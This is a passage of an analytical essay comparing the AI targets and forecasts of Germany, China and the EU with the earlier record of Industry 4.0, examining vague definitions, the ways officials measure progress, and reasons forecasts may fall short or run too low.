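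The values were not new either. In 2013 the German working group had promised that Industrie 4.0 would save resources, help older employees stay in work and leave people more time for creative tasks. Kagermann and Wahlster still describe people as its central concern. The Germans have kept the name Industrie 4.0 and added sustainability and resilience to its aims, while the Commission has put much the same aims under the name Industry 5.0. In both cases, officials changed the programme's aims before anyone had established whether it had raised productivity.

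## AI strategies and their forecasts compared with the Industry 4.0 record

Governments now expect from AI much of what they expected from Industry 4.0. Germany wants a tenth of its economic output to be "AI-based" by 2030, China wants smart devices and AI agents to exceed 90 percent penetration by then, and the European Commission wants to mobilise €200 billion of investment. These targets are not due yet, but the date for an earlier German AI forecast has passed, and it turned out much like the Industry 4.0 forecasts of 2014 and 2015.

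### The German forecast of 2018

Germany adopted its first AI strategy in November 2018. The government promised at least 100 additional professorships and about €3 billion by 2025, which it later raised to €5 billion. Officials can count the professorships and the money, but these figures don't measure whether companies are doing better.

The growth figure again came from a ministry-commissioned study. In 2018 the Berlin institute iit estimated for the economics ministry that AI would raise the value added of German manufacturing by about €32 billion within five years, roughly a third of the sector's expected growth. Leo Wangler, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written the ministry's 2015 comparison of Industry 4.0 forecasts.

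Real value added in German manufacturing was about 1 percent lower in 2023 than in 2018, so the forecast growth, a third of which was supposed to come from AI, did not happen. AI could still have added the forecast €32 billion if output would otherwise have fallen by about another 5 percent. That is hard to believe, because only about a tenth of EU manufacturers used AI even in 2024. Even if the German users were large companies that produced a quarter of the industry's output, AI would have had to raise their output by about 20 percent.

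### Numbers due between 2027 and 2034

Germany's current target comes from the High-Tech Agenda, a technology strategy that the cabinet adopted in July 2025. The research ministry added a detailed AI roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), in May 2026. China's figures come from the guideline for its AI Plus initiative, which the State Council (2025) issued in August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) set the EU's investment and data-centre targets. The most recent figure, for computing power, is a proposal from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, who presented a draft strategy on 30 November 2026.

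| Number | Kind of statement | Starting point | Due | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: 10% of output "AI-based" | Target | None given | 2030 | No definition of "AI-based" |
| Germany: over 50% of manufacturing SMEs use AI in core processes | Target | None given | 2029 | The indicator counts any use of AI |
| Germany: 4,000 AI start-ups | Target | About 1,000 in 2025 | 2030 | No definition of an AI start-up |
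| Germany: €440 billion of value added | Potential estimate | None given | 2034 | No adoption rate attached |
| China: penetration of smart devices and agents above 70%, then 90% | Target | None given | 2027 and 2030 | No definition of penetration |
| EU: €200 billion of AI investment | Target | €150 billion already pledged | No date | Unclear what is additional |
| EU: data-centre capacity at least tripled | Target | Capacity in 2025 | 2030 to 2032 | No unit of capacity attached |
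| EU: 15% of the world's AI computing power | Proposal for a target | Under 5% in 2026 | 2030 | No official count of the world total |

### What "AI-based" could mean

The German target is less precise than its percentage and year suggest. The research ministry set eight milestones for reaching it, such as 100 examples of successful technology transfer by 2028, but none measures the 10 percent. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported the target as "AI-related activities" making up 10 percent of output, which may or may not be the same thing. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a government web page, describes AI as programs that make decisions or solve problems independently on the basis of data, a definition that includes spam filters.

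Ten percent of German GDP is roughly €450 billion. Whether Germany can reach it depends almost entirely on what officials count:

- **Sales of AI products.** The roadmap cites a forecast by the data company Statista that the German AI market will be worth €53 billion in 2032, or a little over 1 percent of today's GDP. If these sales are what counts, the target is out of reach.
- **The output of every company that uses AI.** A fifth of EU companies with at least ten employees did so in 2025, and large companies were more likely to. Germany would almost certainly have met the target before the ministry published the roadmap.
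- **The extra value added that AI brings about.** IW Consult puts the potential at €440 billion in 2034. Germany would have to realise all of it four years early.

A version with a definite answer could be: "Will companies that depend on AI to make their main product or service produce at least 10 percent of Germany's gross value added in 2030?" Destatis already surveys companies about their use of IT and could ask whether they would lose more than half of a week's output if their AI systems failed for that week. It would need to start asking in 2027 to establish a baseline, and the first published result for 2030 would settle the question. A yes would not prove that AI had made companies more productive, because losing any tool they rely on, such as email, would also disrupt their work.

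The target for small companies is clearer, but the roadmap words it in two ways. The milestone is for more than half of manufacturing SMEs to use AI in their core processes by 2029, while the indicator next to it is the share of SMEs that use AI. A metalworking shop whose owner drafts quotations with a chatbot would count under the indicator but not under the milestone, so officials will be able to choose which result to report in 2029.

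Other parts of the roadmap are easier to check. The ministry wants Germany to double its computing capacity by 2030 and quadruple the part for AI and supercomputing, measured by the electrical load of the data centres. The ministry calls the roadmap version 1.0 and plans to work out how to measure its effects along the way. Bitkom had asked for digital monitoring tools in its *Wegweiser für die Hightech-Republik* (2025), published the same month as the High-Tech Agenda.

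Governments can miss a target even when it has a clear measure. Germany has long aimed to spend 3.5 percent of GDP on research and development. Statisticians measure this spending every year, and according to a Bundestag paper it has stagnated at 3.1 percent.

### A serviceable market becomes a forecast

The growth figures in the German roadmap come from some of the same organisations as the Industry 4.0 forecasts. The ministry writes that current studies "forecast" an achievable market of €664 billion for German suppliers, citing BCG and UnternehmerTUM, a start-up centre in Munich. The roadmap later rounds this to €660 billion and describes it as a worldwide market potential by 2030. A footnote identifies the figure as the serviceable market, which means the sales German companies could compete for. If five bakeries compete for €1 million of bread sales in a town, each has a serviceable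 market of €1 million, but their combined sales cannot exceed €1 million.

The ministry also writes that estimates of the German market potential range from €53 billion to €440 billion. The lower figure is the revenue that companies selling AI would earn in 2032. The higher one is the value added that AI could bring to the economy in 2034, with €330 billion from higher productivity and €110 billion from innovation. Both could be right, because the economy can gain much more from AI than companies earn by selling it. As in the economics ministry's comparison of 2015, officials have compared numbers that measure different things.

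One forecast in the roadmap is unquantified. The ministry says practically every job in Germany will have some connection to AI by 2030. This will probably come true, because even using a spam filter counts as a connection.

### China's AI Plus initiative

Made in China 2025 at least had starting values for most of its national indicators. The AI Plus guideline gives percentages for the "penetration" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents but does not say whether these are percentages of people, households, companies or products sold. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, household appliances and wearables, so a high figure for phones could hide a low one for factory robots.

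How ambitious an adoption target is depends heavily on how much adoption would grow without the policy. If every phone sold from autumn 2025 counts as a smart device and people replace their phones every three years, two thirds of phone owners would have one by autumn 2027 and all of them a year later, even without government action. A factory press can last for decades, so a 70 percent target for presses would be far more ambitious.

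*Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a follow-up policy for manufacturing translated by Georgetown University's CSET, includes selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Officials can always reach that number because they choose which enterprises qualify.

The vagueness may be deliberate, since the market shares in the 2015 roadmap gave foreign governments something specific to object to. The initiative may also be vague because it is so broad, covering industry, consumption, social services and government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) describes the same broadening across Chinese industrial policy, from raw inputs and equipment to services.

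### Mobilising money in the EU, and the audit of 2024

When Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the €200 billion in Paris in February 2025, a group of companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of it, and the Commission planned to add the other €50 billion. Similarly, at least two fifths of the €50 billion for Digitising European Industry was already planned when that programme was launched.

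Nine months before the Paris announcement, the European Court of Auditors published a report on the EU's ambitions for AI, and some of its findings resembled those of the 2020 audit. In 2018 the Commission had set a target of €20 billion of public and private AI investment by the end of 2020, and €20 billion a year over the following decade. It had not agreed with the member states how much each would contribute, had no system for tracking the investment, and had not updated the target. The gap between American and European investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The Commission raised its own research spending as planned, but private companies contributed little more than before, and nobody systematically checked whether anyone used the results.

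The auditors recommended that the European Commission reassess its investment target. The Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) directs about €1 billion towards AI in ten industries and the public sector, and promises a proposal for a new target. By then the Commission had worked out a method with the OECD for measuring public and private AI investment. It also announced an AI Observatory to develop indicators of AI's effects on each sector. This improves on 2016, when the Commission set no outcome indicators. However, it announced the €200 billion before it could measure such investment, and the sector indicators were not ready when it launched the strategy.

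The plans for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, have already changed. In April 2025 the Commission wanted up to five, with €20 billion of investment, and scheduled the call for the end of that year. The call came in July 2026, for up to seven, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Scoring the programme requires keeping the original plan, even though a larger programme that starts late may be better than a small one that starts on time.

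Snabe's draft strategy, a "blueprint" with ten areas for action, is not binding, and the public can comment until 22 January 2027. He had planned to deliver a conventional report in March but decided AI was moving too fast to wait, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). Snabe gave Europe 12 to 18 months to gain momentum. Much like Roland Berger's €605 billion loss, this is a warning rather than a forecast that can be scored. Governments are unlikely to announce that it is too late if Europe is still behind in the summer of 2028.

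His proposed 15 percent share of the world's AI computing power is specific enough to calculate, but like the EU's old target for manufacturing, it depends on how fast everything else grows. Suppose Europe now has 5 units and everyone else has 95. If the others stopped building, Europe would need about 17 units, more than three times what it has. If the others expanded tenfold, to 950 units, Europe would need 168, or 34 times what it has. Tripling data-centre capacity, the Commission's target from 2025, would therefore fall well short unless each data centre also did far more AI computing than before. New chips help, but other countries can buy them too.

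### The same hubs, institutes and people

The EU's Digital Innovation Hubs became European Digital Innovation Hubs under a later funding programme and have been called Experience Centres for AI since December 2025, their third name in ten years. More than 250 of them cover over 85 percent of EU regions. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission gave four success stories from the hubs. In one, a hub helped the Spanish textile company Canmartex develop a camera system that spots faults in knitting machinery as they arise. Another was about an online tool for teaching art. The Commission chose these cases because they show that a hub can help a company, and they do not show how often that happens.

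Germany is also building on existing institutions. The research ministry lists the Mittelstand-Digital centres, which advise small companies, along with the European hubs and DFKI, Wolfgang Wahlster's former institute. It wants to link the federal, regional and European advice centres more closely, six years after the EU's auditors found that the German and European networks only partly overlapped. Plattform Lernende Systeme, a government-backed expert network for AI, describes the High-Tech Agenda as a continuation of the earlier national AI strategy.

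The ministry has also revived the double goal of 2013. It wants Germany to become the leading supplier of industrial AI and, by 2030, the leading market for it. But the indicators for the leading market, which are market shares and the number of German robotics companies, mainly measure supply.

Data spaces, in which companies share data under common rules, may be the most useful thing AI programmes have taken from Industry 4.0. The Commission wants companies to pool production data through trusted third parties so that developers can train AI models for manufacturing. It plans to build on the sector's existing data spaces. The Asset Administration Shell could make data from different factories easier to combine.

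Some people and organisations connect the two periods. Snabe became co-head of SAP in 2010, the year after Henning Kagermann left, and has since chaired the supervisory board of Siemens. Bitkom, which commissioned the €78 billion forecast, welcomed Snabe's draft on the day it appeared and asked for concrete implementation (Bitkom 2026). According to GTAI, Bitkom's vice president, Tanja Rückert, speaks of opening "a new chapter in Industrie 4.0" with AI, digital twins and humanoid robots.

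This continuity means a new programme does not have to spend years setting up offices, but it also makes the effects of each programme harder to separate. If a company connects its machines in 2019 with an Industrie 4.0 grant and uses the data to train an AI system in 2028, officials from both programmes can claim the same savings.

### A task force and a ban

An organisation can operate without defining the label in its name. On 4 October 2026, US President Donald Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by national intelligence director Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The task force can meet and hire people without defining superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than humans. Ministries and committees could use the name Industrie 4.0 in the same way.

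A ban needs a definition because companies have to know what they may build. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. A supporter could answer that the law has to cover earlier systems because a ban limited to finished superintelligence would come too late. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

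Italian lawmakers faced a milder version of this problem when they wrote "4.0" into tax law. They required a connection to the company's IT system, a clear condition that a company could meet without ever using the data. A ban based on the computing power used to train a model would have a similar loophole, since a developer with a more efficient method could stay below the limit.

### Why AI forecasts may fail in the same way

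The best reason to expect a repeat is that AI in a factory depends on work that most companies never finished under Industry 4.0. For example, a model that predicts when a milling tool will break has to learn from past breakages, so the company needs records of the time of each one, the tool, the material, and the vibration and motor load just before. If workers enter breakages by hand at the end of a shift, the recorded times may be hours out, and even a better model will be trained on the wrong vibration readings.

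The German research ministry expects AI to spread unevenly too. Citing IAB, it names 43 industries where AI is highly relevant. It expects adoption to be very fast in pharmaceuticals and cars, moderate in healthcare and farming, and rather slow in construction. A forecast that applies the fastest adopters' gains to the whole economy would repeat the mistake of 2014.

AI adoption figures are also as loosely defined as those for Industry 4.0. If they rise to 75 percent and productivity hardly changes, economists will again have to work out whether the technology fell short of the forecasts or most companies barely used it.

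### Why they may be too low instead

Researchers can test AI directly by giving a model problems with known answers and comparing its results with those of earlier models within days. Industry 4.0 forecasters had no such test for smart factories, so they relied on what managers hoped for. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take an expert up to a day. The model got 49 right. Such tests show that the technology works and is improving fast. They are weaker evidence of how it will perform in factories, because production problems, unlike exam questions, often come without all the information needed to solve them.

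Companies can also adopt AI for design, purchasing, planning and customer service without buying new machines, and can start with a software subscription. More than a billion people already use AI, and use among EU companies rose by almost half in 2025. The spread of AI-controlled robots still depends on the slow replacement of equipment, as much of Industry 4.0 did.

AI may also take over part of the groundwork. It is now very good at writing software, and could write the interfaces that engineers still have to build for each project. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). An AI model could also compare thousands of parts records and flag the ones that contradict each other. Someone may still have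 to measure the parts in question, but this would be a much smaller job. AI's potential to do the groundwork seems the strongest argument against the analogy, because the groundwork is what held Industry 4.0 back.

Private spending is also on a different scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). BCG had estimated that German manufacturers would need €250 billion for Industry 4.0 over a decade. The Commission's €1 billion for the Apply AI Strategy is far smaller than either. If AI transforms European industry by 2030, most of the change would probably have happened without the strategy, so governments could meet their targets and still deserve little credit. If it does not, a shortage of money for data centres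 will probably not be the reason.

Some forecasts from the Industry 4.0 period were fairly accurate. In 2016 and 2017, MERICS, the EU Chamber of Commerce in China and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all warned that Made in China 2025 would create powerful state-backed competitors or distort markets. The U.S. Chamber now considers those warnings measured rather than alarmist. It is judging its own prediction, but Chinese electric car sales support its assessment. Assuming that every industrial programme falls short would have produced a wrong forecast in this case.

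Productivity figures do not yet show which of the two views is right. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The United States has spent more on AI than any other country, but this growth is close to its average since 1947. German productivity has grown by about 1 percent a year since 2015, and Chinese output per worker was projected to grow by 4.5 percent in 2025. These differences are weak evidence about AI's effect, since China was catching up with richer countries long before AI and, as the Bundestag paper notes, European productivity has grown more slowly than American productivity since the early 2000s.

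The American figure fits both a technology that has done little for productivity so far and the early part of a productivity J-curve. A few years may not be enough to tell which explanation is right, since the Fraunhofer forecast still looked on track in 2018.
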